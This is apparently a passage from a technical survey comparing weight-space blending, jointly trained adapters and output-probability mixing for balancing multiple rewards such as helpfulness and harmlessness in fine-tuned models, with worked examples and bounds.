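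The numbers are weaker evidence for Working Hypothesis 2. If the area for retraining is smaller, then somewhere along the curve retraining reached a combination of scores that the blends didn't match. Taken at face value, the Reuters result therefore contradicts the hypothesis. The Reddit result implies that some blends did better than the retrained curve, so the retrained models can't all have been on the true frontier either. Even equal areas would not show that the curves match, because two curves can cross and still enclose the same area.

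The remaining language tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For these, Rame and colleagues compared the blends with a single model trained on both rewards in equal parts, and the curve of blends passed through or near that model's scores. They also averaged four assistant checkpoints, each trained on a different reward model, and the average balanced all four rewards.

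In the assistant task, all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, and they differed only in their architecture and training. The task therefore doesn't test capability against harm, even though its prompts came from a well-known dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A blend of two checkpoints trained on these rewards is a compromise between two imperfect measurements of the same quality. This probably makes the task easier for blending. In other experiments, Rame and colleagues found that blending compares best with retraining when the rewards are similar, and they concede that it is likely to do worse when the rewards are opposed.

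A model made by averaging weights might score well and still write badly. To test for this, Rame and colleagues measured how well other language models could predict the text of the blends' summaries, a common check on fluency. The blends' results fell between those of the endpoints, so averaging had not damaged the writing.

### When blends beat retraining

In one experiment, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on two models of aesthetic taste, called *ava* and *cafe*. The curve of blends lay clearly above the retrained models. A blend with 10% or 20% of the *cafe* checkpoint scored higher than the pure *ava* checkpoint on *ava*'s own score as well as on *cafe*'s.

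This is useful in practice, but it doesn't fully fit the theory. If a blend beats one of its endpoints on both rewards, that endpoint is inefficient, so the line includes at least one model that nobody should choose. It also means that training on *ava* alone had not found the best available *ava* score. In portfolio terms, one of the two funds was inefficient, and mixing it with the other partly made up for that.

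Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging weights has two effects. It mixes the behaviour of the two checkpoints, which alone should do about as well as retraining. It also cancels some of the random error that each training run leaves in the weights, much as a portfolio of two uncorrelated assets has a lower variance than the two assets have on average. A retrained model comes from a single run, so it doesn't get the second benefit.

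If this is right, the comparison is slightly unfair to retraining, because an engineer could also train two models at each value of μ and average them, which would probably move the retrained frontier outward too. The captioning experiments support this, since rewarded soups and model soups worked better together than either did alone.

Retraining can also fall short of the frontier. A change to the weights that raises one reward may lower another, which can stall training on the sum. When a model was trained to locate objects of different sizes in a picture, training on all the sizes together barely changed its performance. Matching such a model is weak evidence that a blend is efficient. Retraining is only a proxy for the true frontier, which is unknown, and Rame and colleagues point out that they claim only progress "towards" Pareto-optimal alignment in their title.

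In a simulation of a walking humanoid, one checkpoint was rewarded for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty on large movements. The blends beat the chord, but a model trained with half the penalty did slightly better than the curve of blends. The blends therefore fell short of the frontier, as in the earlier invented example of the skilled and careful checkpoints.

### Blending back towards the starting model

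The starting model can also be one of the two endpoints. WiSE-FT (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) blends a fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model it started from, to recover general abilities lost in fine-tuning. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The trade-off in WARP is between reward and KL divergence, which the KL penalty uses to measure drift from the reference model. Too much divergence is a warning sign that the model may have forgotten what it learned in pre-training or learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

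WARP has three stages, which Ramé and colleagues tested on Gemma 7B, a chatbot model from Google:

1. Train two or more copies on the same reward, with the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty ties each copy to a running average of its own recent weights, so it can gradually move away from the start.
2. Merge the copies.
3. Interpolate between the merged model and the starting model, using θ(η) = (1−η)θ_start + ηθ_merged.

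Lowering η reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than it reduced the reward. The resulting curves lay above those the original runs traced during training. Merging more copies, up to five, raised the curves further. Repeating the procedure from a blend with η = 0.3 also helped, although in side-by-side comparisons with other chatbots the gains stopped after the third round.

These curves get their shape from the different rates at which KL divergence and reward grow near the starting model. KL divergence is zero at the starting model, its minimum, so it grows roughly with the square of η for small steps away from that model. The reward has no such minimum there, so it grows roughly in proportion to η. Halving η therefore gives up about half of the gain in reward but removes about three quarters of the divergence.

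The same arithmetic applies to a portfolio that includes cash. The starting model is the riskless asset, the merged model is the risky fund, and η is the share of money in the fund. Expected return is proportional to that share, and variance is proportional to its square. This result is the closest to the portfolio theorem of any on blending models, at least for small steps.

The comparison also shows that the shape of the curve is weak evidence of efficiency. Mixing cash with any risky fund, even a poorly chosen one, gives a curve of this kind, but only one mix of risky assets is efficient. Similarly, interpolating from the starting model towards any model with a higher reward will beat the chord near the start, however poorly that model was trained. To establish that the blends are efficient, one would have to show that the merged model lies in the best direction.

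Comparing the blends with the original training runs is a harder test than comparing them with the chord, and the blends passed it. But the merged model drew on at least two training runs, while each of the curves it beat came from one, so some of the advantage may be due to merging and the extra computation. Also, a low KL divergence only means that the model still behaves much like its starting point, whether or not that was safe.

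In stage 2, Ramé and colleagues also found that the updates from separate training runs, meaning the changes from the starting weights, were nearly perpendicular. The midpoint of two perpendicular updates of equal length is only 71% as long as either. An ordinary half-and-half blend is therefore closer to the starting model than either endpoint is, and part of what looks like a compromise between the endpoints may be weaker fine-tuning.

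To avoid this, WARP merges along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the full length of the updates. For two perpendicular updates, it adds 71% of each to the starting weights. The merged models earned higher rewards than straight-line blends, with slightly more divergence. The coefficients add up to 1.41, so this step is no longer interpolation and corresponds to an investor borrowing money to invest more in both funds.

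### Simulated traffic, and a bound

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, applied rewarded soups to testing self-driving cars. Their system, SAGE, predicts the path of a nearby vehicle rather than text. They fine-tuned it to produce paths that endanger the car being tested. Such paths are often unrealistic (the vehicle may spin on the spot, for example), so danger trades off against realism.

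SAGE trains two checkpoints from the same pre-trained model, one with a weight of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism, and the other with the weights reversed. Both checkpoints are therefore already compromises, unlike those in rewarded soups. When using a blend, SAGE generates several candidate paths and picks the one that scores best by the user's preference, so the user's control comes partly from this selection.

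Nie and colleagues report results at three settings, from full weight on realism to full weight on danger. Against a car that replayed a recorded drive, the paths caused collisions in 16%, 50% and 76% of cases, and the penalty for unnatural behaviour was 0.33, 0.48 and 1.43. If the middle setting is the equal blend, it beats the chord on both measures, since the halfway values are 46% and 0.88. Against a trained driver that could react, the collision rates were 11%, 14% and 28%. Here the middle setting falls well short of the halfway value of 20%, though it is still better than halfway on realism. Fine-tuning had not targeted collisions with a driver that reacts, so a blend can meet the chord condition on the training reward and miss it on the outcome that matters.

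They also compared blending weights with averaging the two models' predicted paths, and with averaging the scores the models gave to possible destinations. Blending weights gave more realism at every level of danger. In image captioning, however, Rame and colleagues had found that averaging the outputs did better than blending weights, though it took twice as much compute to run.

It is possible to see how both results can occur. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between a model's output and an ideal output. Averaging the outputs of two models in proportions 1−λ and λ always reduces the loss below the weighted average of their losses, by

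½λ(1−λ)D,

where D is the average squared difference between their outputs. Blending the weights reduces it by approximately

½λ(1−λ)K,

where K is the second derivative of the loss along the line between the checkpoints, a measure of how strongly the loss curves upward. If the output were linear in the weights, K would equal D and the two methods would give the same result. Any difference comes from the non-linearity of the network, which can help or hurt. When K is negative, the blend is worse than the chord.

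Rame and colleagues explain why blending weights works by arguing that it gives nearly the same outputs as blending the models' outputs directly. They show that, for checkpoints close together, the two results differ by an amount that shrinks with the square of the distance between the checkpoints.

Nie and colleagues prove a bound that also depends on this squared distance. It concerns the loss from using the best blend when the ideal would be a model trained for the user's exact preference. The proof assumes that the slope of each reward changes at a limited rate, at most L per unit of distance, and that each reward curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least m. Let d be the distance between the checkpoints θ₁ and θ₂, each the best possible for its own mixed reward. The argument has three steps:

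1. The slope of each checkpoint's reward is zero at that checkpoint. At any blend, it can therefore be at most L times the distance back to the checkpoint, which is no more than d.
2. The user's reward is a combination of the two checkpoints' rewards, so its slope at the blend is at most some constant times d.
3. A function that curves downward at a rate of at least m can't be far below its maximum where its slope is small. The shortfall is at most the slope squared, divided by 2m.

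The loss is therefore at most C·d², where C depends on L, m, the user's preference and the mix of rewards used in training. Since fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, Nie and colleagues conclude that the blends closely approximate the frontier. They acknowledge that downward curvature everywhere is a strong assumption and defend it only near a good solution.

Even with that assumption, a small distance between the checkpoints doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the reward being traded. The same conditions imply that moving from θ₁ to θ₂ lowers the first checkpoint's reward by between (m/2)d² and (L/2)d². Halving the distance cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter, but it cuts both of these limits to a quarter too, so the loss could remain the same fraction of the reward being traded however close the checkpoints are. For portfolios, the loss is exactly zero at any distance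 because the whole problem uses a single covariance matrix. Two rewards can curve differently in different directions, and a bound that uses only L, m and d doesn't account for whether they do.

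## The case that a straight line in weight space misses the frontier

Two rewards rarely depend on a model's weights in the same way. One weight may matter a lot for capability and hardly at all for safety, while the reverse is true of another. A good compromise would keep the first weight close to its value in the capable checkpoint and the second close to its value in the safe checkpoint. Interpolation can't do this because it moves every weight the same fraction λ of the way from one checkpoint to the other. Rame and colleagues worked out much of this objection in the appendix to the paper in which they proposed rewarded soups.

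### The curve of best weights

A smooth reward is approximately quadratic near its best point. Suppose that two rewards are exactly quadratic, with best points θ₁ and θ₂:

R₁(θ) = R₁(θ₁) − (θ − θ₁)'H₁(θ − θ₁)

R₂(θ) = R₂(θ₂) − (θ − θ₂)'H₂(θ − θ₂)

The curvature matrices H₁ and H₂ describe how fast each reward falls as the weights move away from that reward's best point in each direction. Both are symmetric and positive definite, so each reward falls in every direction.

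Someone who gives the second reward an importance of μ wants to maximise (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂. Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives

(1−μ)H₁(θ − θ₁) + μH₂(θ − θ₂) = 0,

and so the best weights are

θ*(μ) = [(1−μ)H₁ + μH₂]⁻¹[(1−μ)H₁θ₁ + μH₂θ₂].

As μ goes from 0 to 1, these weights run from θ₁ to θ₂ and pass through every efficient model. The formula still averages the two checkpoints, but it weights them by matrices instead of numbers, so the proportions can differ between directions in weight space.

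If H₂ is c times H₁, the matrices cancel. The best weights are then an ordinary blend with λ = cμ/(1−μ+cμ), and closure and spanning both hold. For other matrices, the efficient path is straight only if H₁(θ₂ − θ₁) is a multiple of H₂(θ₂ − θ₁). When it isn't, the path meets the straight line only at the two checkpoints, and every blend in between is inefficient. With billions of weights, the condition would be very unlikely to hold exactly, so the practical question is how much the blends lose.

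A mean-variance investor's efficient portfolios lie on a straight line because expected return is linear in the holdings, which leaves the covariance matrix as the only curvature matrix. If capability were likewise linear in the weights, with slope g, the efficient models would be θ₂ + tH₂⁻¹g for different values of t, which is also a straight line. The path of efficient models bends because capability has a curvature of its own.

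### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its capability is −(4x² + y²) and its safety is −((x−1)² + 4(y−1)²). Capability is highest at (0, 0) and depends mostly on x, while safety is highest at (1, 1) and depends mostly on y.

| Model | Weights | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable checkpoint | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Safe checkpoint | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
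| Half-and-half blend | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best weights for μ = 0.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The weights (0.2, 0.8) score better than the blend on both objectives, because they keep x close to its best value for capability and move y most of the way to its best value for safety. An engineer who compared the blend only with the chord, whose midpoint is −2.5 on both objectives, would miss this and think the blend excellent.

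Changing λ doesn't help. A blend with proportion λ has a capability of −5λ² and a safety of −5(1−λ)². At λ = 0.2 these are −0.2 and −3.2, but the safest model with a capability of −0.2 has a safety of about −2.17.

### How much a blend can lose

Rame and colleagues prove two results about quadratic rewards. Lemma 2 covers the easy case, in which each reward falls equally fast in all directions, so that Hᵢ is a number ηᵢ times the identity matrix. For any number of rewards with importances μᵢ, the best weights are

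Σᵢ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σᵢ μᵢηᵢ.

In this blend, each λᵢ is proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so the right proportions still differ from the importances. If two rewards matter equally but the second falls four times as fast, the best blend takes 80% from the second checkpoint.

For two rewards, Lemma 3 lets the curvature vary between directions. It assumes that both matrices are diagonal, so each weight affects the rewards separately from the others. This is less restrictive than it sounds because a change of coordinates can make any two positive definite matrices diagonal at once while keeping straight lines straight.

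Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the curvatures of the first and second reward in direction j, and let dⱼ be the difference between the checkpoints in that direction. M is the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction, whichever is the larger. The proof has three steps:

1. In direction j, the best proportion is λⱼ = μbⱼ/((1−μ)aⱼ + μbⱼ).
2. Using a single λ everywhere loses Σⱼ pⱼ(λ − λⱼ)², where pⱼ = ((1−μ)aⱼ + μbⱼ)dⱼ². The best single λ is therefore the average of the λⱼ, weighted by pⱼ. The loss is their weighted variance, times the sum of the pⱼ.
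3. Since no curvature ratio exceeds M, all the λⱼ lie within a limited range, and this limits their variance.

The bound is simplest when each reward falls by the same amount Δ between its own checkpoint and the other one. The loss is then at most

Δ · μ²(1−μ)²(M−1)² / (μ(1−μ)(M−1)² + M).

For μ = 0.5 this reduces to (Δ/4)·((M−1)/(M+1))². In the example, M is 4 and Δ is 5, so the bound is 0.45, exactly the gap between −1.25 and −0.8. The example reaches the bound because both of its directions have the most extreme ratio allowed.

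The rewards can be scaled so that each checkpoint scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. If both rewards matter equally, the chord then averages 0.5 and the best blend averages 0.75, whatever M is. The best possible model also averages 0.75 if M is 1, but it can average up to 0.78 if M is 2, 0.84 if M is 4 and 0.92 if M is 10. As M grows, this limit approaches 1, where a single model would match each specialist on that specialist's own reward.

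In a real network, some directions must barely affect one of the rewards, so M is probably enormous and the bound guarantees very little. But M describes only the most extreme direction, while the loss is a weighted variance over all of them. Directions in which the two checkpoints hardly differ get almost no weight, so the loss can be small even when M is huge.

### Rewards that pull apart

Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments, which used several measures of word overlap as rewards, fit this account. BLEU1 counts matching words, BLEU4 counts longer matching phrases, ROUGE gives higher scores to captions that leave little out, and METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. With BLEU4 and ROUGE, a relatively similar pair, the blends clearly outperformed retraining. With BLEU1 and ROUGE the two methods performed about equally, and with BLEU1 and METEOR retraining did better. METEOR was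 the outlier, since training on it made the other scores worse.

Even where the two methods performed equally well, the blends were not the best available. Rame and colleagues trained a third checkpoint on an equal mix of BLEU1 and ROUGE, and blending each specialist with it gave better results than blending the specialists with each other. They accept that this counts against strict Pareto optimality. Two short segments can follow a curve more closely than a single long one. In the two-weight example, adding (0.2, 0.8) as a third checkpoint raises the safety available at a capability of −0.2 from −3.2 to −2.25, close to the best possible −2.17.

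The experiment most relevant to safety used an image generator. Rame and colleagues added a third reward, *nsfw* ("not safe for work"), to the two models of aesthetic taste, *ava* and *cafe*. It estimates how likely an image is to be safe by comparing it with a list of unsafe words. They fine-tuned one checkpoint on each reward and blended the three, but a single model trained on all three rewards scored higher than the blend.

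The *nsfw* reward was inversely related to image quality, because the detector flags poor images less often. A generator can therefore get a higher safety score by making worse images. This is partly a flaw in the detector, but a language model can similarly become harmless by refusing everything.

Rame and colleagues give two possible reasons why blending does worse with opposed rewards. One is that the checkpoints end up further apart, which may break the linear connection between them. The other is that more diverse rewards have curvatures that differ more, which makes M larger. As a remedy for the image generator, they suggest first training on all three rewards together, then fine-tuning a specialist on each reward from that improved starting point, and finally blending the specialists.

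Blending two models can give poor results even when their rewards are similar, if the models are not linearly connected in weight space. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from several teachers' preferences, reports a test on a simulated cheetah. One teacher weighted two objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reversed those weights. The two control networks shared their initial weights but apparently no pre-training, and blending them gave poor compromises. This fits the earlier finding by Frankle and colleagues that a shared random start is not enough to ensure that two networks are linearly connected.

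The second reason needs qualifying, because opposed rewards can have identical curvatures. Suppose two rewards have the same sensitivity to each weight but peak at very different weight values. The conflict is severe, but M is 1 and the blends are efficient. If the rewards are sensitive to different weights, M is large and one model could nearly match both specialists, so blending sacrifices some of each reward unnecessarily.

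Capability and safety probably conflict in both ways. When someone asks for help with a crime, the most helpful answer is often the most harmful, and no choice of weights can change that. But a model can refuse such requests and still be good at algebra. If algebra and refusal depend on largely different directions in weight space, a half-and-half blend may be worse at both than it needs to be.

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested blending on a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained separate checkpoints for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The helpful checkpoint scored 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.15 on harmlessness, while the harmless one scored −0.83 and 1.62.

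| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three checkpoints' scores | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Equal blend of their weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The blend beat the average on helpfulness but fell below it on the other two rewards. Shi and colleagues tested ten blends of all three checkpoints, and each fell below the corresponding weighted average on at least one reward, sometimes only slightly. Working Hypothesis 1, the chord condition, therefore failed here. Quadratic rewards can't produce this result, because every blend would then beat the chord. The quadratic theory may therefore be too optimistic about blending real models with conflicting rewards.

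### A network whose blends cannot be optimal

Shi and colleagues also prove that the best weights for a mix of the rewards do not always lie among the blends. Their theorem covers training with the usual KL penalty and with most of its alternatives. For the KL penalty, the counterexample is small enough to check by hand.

There are three possible answers and three rewards. Reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the other two. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3, and the KL penalty has strength 1. The best model for a reward then gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to that answer's reward.

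The network has two layers. The first multiplies an input of 1 by three weights, and the second multiplies the three results by a 3-by-3 table of weights to produce a score for each of three answers. The network gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so adding the same number to all three scores does not change the probabilities.

Checkpoint i has a 1 in position i of the first layer, a 1 in row i, column i of the second, and zeros everywhere else. It gives answer i a score of 1 and the others 0, which is optimal for reward i. Blending the three checkpoints in proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ multiplies checkpoint i's entry in each layer by λᵢ, so answer i gets a score of λᵢ × λᵢ = λᵢ².

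Suppose a user gives the three rewards importances of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best model's scores are then t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some number t. A blend could only produce these scores if its proportions were √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Their sum is smallest at t = 0, where they are 0, about 0.577 and about 0.816. That sum is about 1.39, but a blend's proportions must add up to 1, so no blend is optimal for this user.

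The loss is modest, however. The best blend takes about 30% from the second checkpoint and 70% from the third. Measured by reward minus the KL penalty, it falls about 12% short of the best model's improvement over the reference model. The theorem also proves only that such networks exist. Shi and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, blending weights is the same as averaging the models' scores for each possible next word, which is optimal under a KL penalty. The counterexample works because fine-tuning changes two layers that multiply each other.

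Even when the best model is a blend, its λ can depend on μ in a complicated way. Setting λ equal to μ can therefore give poor results elsewhere, though it came close to the best blend in Rame and colleagues' captioning test.

Blending can also fail because different weights can produce the same behaviour, as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) did in the toy network. Attention, a part of language models, multiplies two tables of weights together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained two checkpoints, for relevance and factuality, and then reversed both signs in the last two layers of one of them. Blending the weights had performed about as well as combining the models' outputs, but it was noticeably worse after the change, even though both checkpoints behaved exactly as before. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this.

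### Training one model for every trade-off

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that rewarded soups produce the intermediate models with a combination rule, without training them for their own trade-offs. An alternative is to train a single model on the whole range by varying the importance μ during training, so that the model learns to do well on the mixed reward for whichever μ it receives.

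These methods differ mainly in how they supply μ. Some put it in the prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that build it into the weights. Panacea uses it to scale certain directions in an adapter, and Conditional Language Policy (CLP) feeds it into the attention layers. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi, Rame and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLP beat existing methods on two summarisation datasets.

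Karouzos and Aletras (2026) make the most direct comparison with plain blending in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. They trained four language models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using their own versions of several methods and a new one called LambdaMix. They tested each method at eleven balances between the two goals and measured the area made up of all the score pairs that at least one of its settings matched or beat, so a larger area is better.

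| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blending | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| Panacea | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| MOC, from He and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.527 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| CLP, with μ in the prompt | 0.440 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

Training a single model to cover every trade-off does not always work better than plain blending. CLP did better than blending on three of the four models, but Panacea and MOC did worse on all four. These were adapted versions of the methods, and the originals might have done better.

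LambdaMix beat plain blending on all four, even though it also moves along a straight line in weight space. It trains one adapter per objective and adds them to the original model in proportions λ₁ and λ₂. Plain blending trains its two endpoints separately, without regard to the mixtures between them, whereas Karouzos and Aletras train the two adapters together. At each step they choose the proportions, generate answers with that mixture of adapters, and score the answers with the rewards weighted in the same proportions. Training can therefore find a line along which all the mixtures score well.

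On the two larger Qwen models, every plain blend was worse on both objectives than some setting of LambdaMix, and so were the endpoint models. Closure is a claim about blends of efficient options. Because these endpoints weren't efficient, the result doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the straight line between them.

A further experiment on Qwen3.5 9B suggests that the line accounted for less than half of LambdaMix's advantage over plain blending. Karouzos and Aletras trained the same pair of adapters with both the mixture and the reward balance fixed at half and half. Changing λ afterwards barely changed this model's behaviour, yet the model covered an area of 0.820, so roughly 60% of the advantage was present without any training on different trade-offs.

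The results also cast doubt on using retrained models as the standard for efficiency. Karouzos and Aletras retrained separate models at five balances of the two objectives. On Qwen3.5 9B, LambdaMix at its half-and-half setting scored higher on both objectives than any of these models. The retrained models covered 0.739 on Qwen3 4B and 0.741 on Qwen3.5 9B, and plain blending covered about as much, although it had eleven settings instead of five. Under the usual comparison with retrained models, plain blending would therefore look almost efficient.

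On Olmo, plain blending did far better than retraining, which covered only 0.463. The gap is hard to interpret because the blends' scores ranged much more widely than the retrained models' scores, even though the two sets should have had the same endpoints.

LambdaMix also did better than plain blending at solving mathematics problems while following formatting instructions. Its advantage was less consistent in rewriting comments to reveal less about their authors, where plain blending remained competitive at some balances on Qwen3.5 9B.

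### What a defender of blending can reply

When fine-tuned checkpoints are close together, a blend can't lose much reward in absolute terms, but the loss needn't shrink as a share of the reward being traded. In the two-weight example, the half-and-half blend loses 9% of that reward however close together the checkpoints are. The bound that Nie and colleagues proved for SAGE also limits only the absolute loss.

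Closeness between the two models helps more when it comes from a strong KL penalty. If each objective is a reward minus the same penalty, the penalty adds the same curvature to both objectives near the reference model. When that curvature is much larger than the curvature of the rewards, H₁ and H₂ are nearly equal and the efficient path is nearly straight, as it is for portfolios with their single covariance matrix. But a strong penalty also keeps both models close to where they started, which leaves less skill or safety to trade.

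Another reply is to use a different λ for each weight. In the two-weight example, a proportion of 0.2 for x and 0.8 for y gives exactly the best compromise. Rame and colleagues suggest combining rewarded soups with a merging method that sets a separate coefficient for each weight using the Fisher matrix, an estimate of the curvature. This estimate is difficult to compute for billions of weights.

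A separate coefficient for each layer would be simpler. Since the loss is a variance, this would remove the part due to differences between layers but not the part due to differences within them. It would help most if capability and safety depended on different layers, and not at all if every layer contained the same mixture of both.

Treating weights differently from one another seems to achieve little without an estimate of the curvature. Karouzos and Aletras tested TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves disagreements about their sign, and DARE, which discards 90% of the changes and enlarges the rest. On the three Qwen models, both covered almost the same area as plain blending, differing by less than 0.006.

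An engineer can also train a few more checkpoints and blend only neighbouring ones. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) describes a version of this, which produces a model for a new balance by interpolating between the two trained models with the nearest balances on either side. The paper points out that nothing guarantees the result will behave like a model trained for the new balance. With quadratic rewards, though, the loss from interpolating shrinks quickly as checkpoints get closer, because neighbouring checkpoints come from similar mixes of the rewards and their objectives therefore have similar curvatures. Once the checkpoints are close together, halving the distance between them cuts the loss to about a sixteenth.

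## The view that mixing is exact for output probabilities

A model's weights affect its users only through the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and an engineer can mix these probabilities instead of the weights. For models trained with the usual KL penalty, a theorem very close to two-fund separation then holds. The best compromise between two rewards is exactly a mix of the probabilities from the models trained on each reward alone, however non-linear their networks are.

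### The product formula

Fix a question, and let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y. Let π_ref be the reference model. Training on a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β aims to maximise

E[r(y)] − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where E is the average over the model's answers and the sum runs over all possible answers. The reward term is linear in the probabilities, as expected return is linear in the holdings, and the KL divergence takes the place of variance. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, shows that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. The best model is therefore

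π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now take two rewards, r₁ and r₂, whose best models are π₁ and π₂. A user who gives the second reward an importance of μ wants the best model for (1−μ)r₁ + μr₂. Putting this sum into the formula splits the exponential into two factors, and each factor can take its share of π_ref. The result is

π_μ(y) ∝ π₁(y)^(1−μ) · π₂(y)^μ,

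where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to 1. The log-probability of each answer is a weighted average of the specialists' log-probabilities, minus a constant. The engineer can compute it without knowing either reward. The right proportion is also simply μ, which is not generally true of blended weights.

If each objective is a reward minus the same penalty, spanning and closure both follow. Both objectives are strictly concave in the probabilities, so the efficient models are exactly those that are best for some value of μ from 0 to 1. The formula produces all of them from π₁ and π₂, which is spanning. Mixing two of these models gives the model for a value of μ between theirs, which is closure.

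Besides keeping the model close to its starting point, the KL penalty ensures that every answer keeps some probability, which reflects the answer's reward. Without the penalty, each specialist would always give its highest-reward answer, and its probabilities would contain no information about the others. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four answers. The first is best for one reward and terrible for the other, and the second is the reverse. One of the remaining two is a decent compromise, and the other is mediocre on both rewards. One specialist always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second, so no method that uses only the specialists can identify the compromise.

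Shi and colleagues also derive the best mix for several other penalties. The mix can still be computed from two specialists and the reference model, but with a different kind of average.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can refuse a request, answer it carefully or answer it without restriction. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. The helpful model's probabilities for the three responses are in the ratio 1:4:9, and the harmless model's are in the ratio 9:4:1. The rewards are then the natural logarithms of these numbers, so the careful answer scores 1.39 on both rewards, while each of the other responses scores 2.20 on one reward and 0 on the other.

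| Model | Refuse | Careful | Unrestricted | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.268 |
| Harmless | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.55 | 1.81 | 0.268 |
| Product, μ = 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.010 |
| Coin toss between the two | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.005 |

The product multiplies each pair of numbers and takes the square root, which gives the ratio 3:4:3. The coin toss averages the probabilities, so the careful answer stays at 0.286. After subtracting the penalty, the product scores 1.204 on each objective and the coin toss scores 1.176. The untrained reference model scores 1.195, so in this example tossing a coin between the two trained models is worse than using the reference model.

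Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the product as seeking consensus and the average as seeking coverage. An answer must be likely under both models to be likely under the product, but being likely under one is enough for the average. They show that the product minimises the weighted sum of its KL divergences from the models, and that the average minimises the same sum with each divergence taken in the opposite direction. The first sum matters here because a model's penalised score on each reward equals the score of that reward's specialist minus β times the model's KL divergence from that specialist.

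The theorem applies only to someone who counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. A model that always answered carefully would score 1.39 on both rewards, compared with 1.21 for the product. But its KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.10, so its penalised score would be only 0.29.

### The reference model as the riskless asset

Different users may want penalties of different strengths. Suppose an engineer has trained both specialists at strength β and wants the best compromise at strength β/k. The same substitution gives

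π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−k) · π₁(y)^(k(1−μ)) · π₂(y)^(kμ).

The reference model is now a third fund that corresponds to cash, as the starting model did in WARP. Its exponent is 1 − k, where k is the sum of the specialists' exponents. If k is below 1, the user keeps part of the portfolio in the reference model, and if k is above 1, the reference model's exponent is negative, which corresponds to borrowing.

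*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and focuses on the case of a single reward. In that case, two funds, the reference model and one trained model, are enough, just as cash and one risky mix are enough in Tobin's theorem. Two rewards require a third fund, for the same reason that an investor with a target for dividend income needs an extra one.

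In the example, setting k to 10 gives each specialist an exponent of 5 and the reference model an exponent of −9. The careful answer then has a probability of 90%.

The third fund is useful even to someone who only wants to change μ. At a fixed β, the opposed rewards largely cancel in the middle, so the product has a KL divergence of only 0.010, while each specialist has 0.268. A user willing to accept a divergence of 0.268 could raise k to about 5.2, which would give the careful answer a probability of 69% and raise both rewards from 1.21 to 1.30. Varying μ alone therefore doesn't trace the best rewards for a given amount of divergence.

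### From whole answers to single tokens

The formula applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rescaling the product exactly would require summing over every possible answer. Practical methods instead multiply the two models' probabilities for the next token, rescale those, choose a token and repeat. This is the same as averaging the logits, the scores that a network converts into next-token probabilities.

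Mixing over whole answers and mixing token by token can give different results. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, the models agree on the rest. After the second, there are two possible endings, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. For whole answers, the half-and-half product gives the first opening a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.3, so the first has a probability of 62.5%. Token by token, each opening has a probability of 50%, because later disagreement doesn't affect how the opening is mixed.

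Chan and colleagues found a severe case of this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions likely under both. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan", while multiplying token by token put relatively more weight on "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. They then scored 200 completions under a prompt describing someone who was both a physicist and an author. The whole-completion product correlated with these scores at 0.958, but the token-by-token product correlated at only 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

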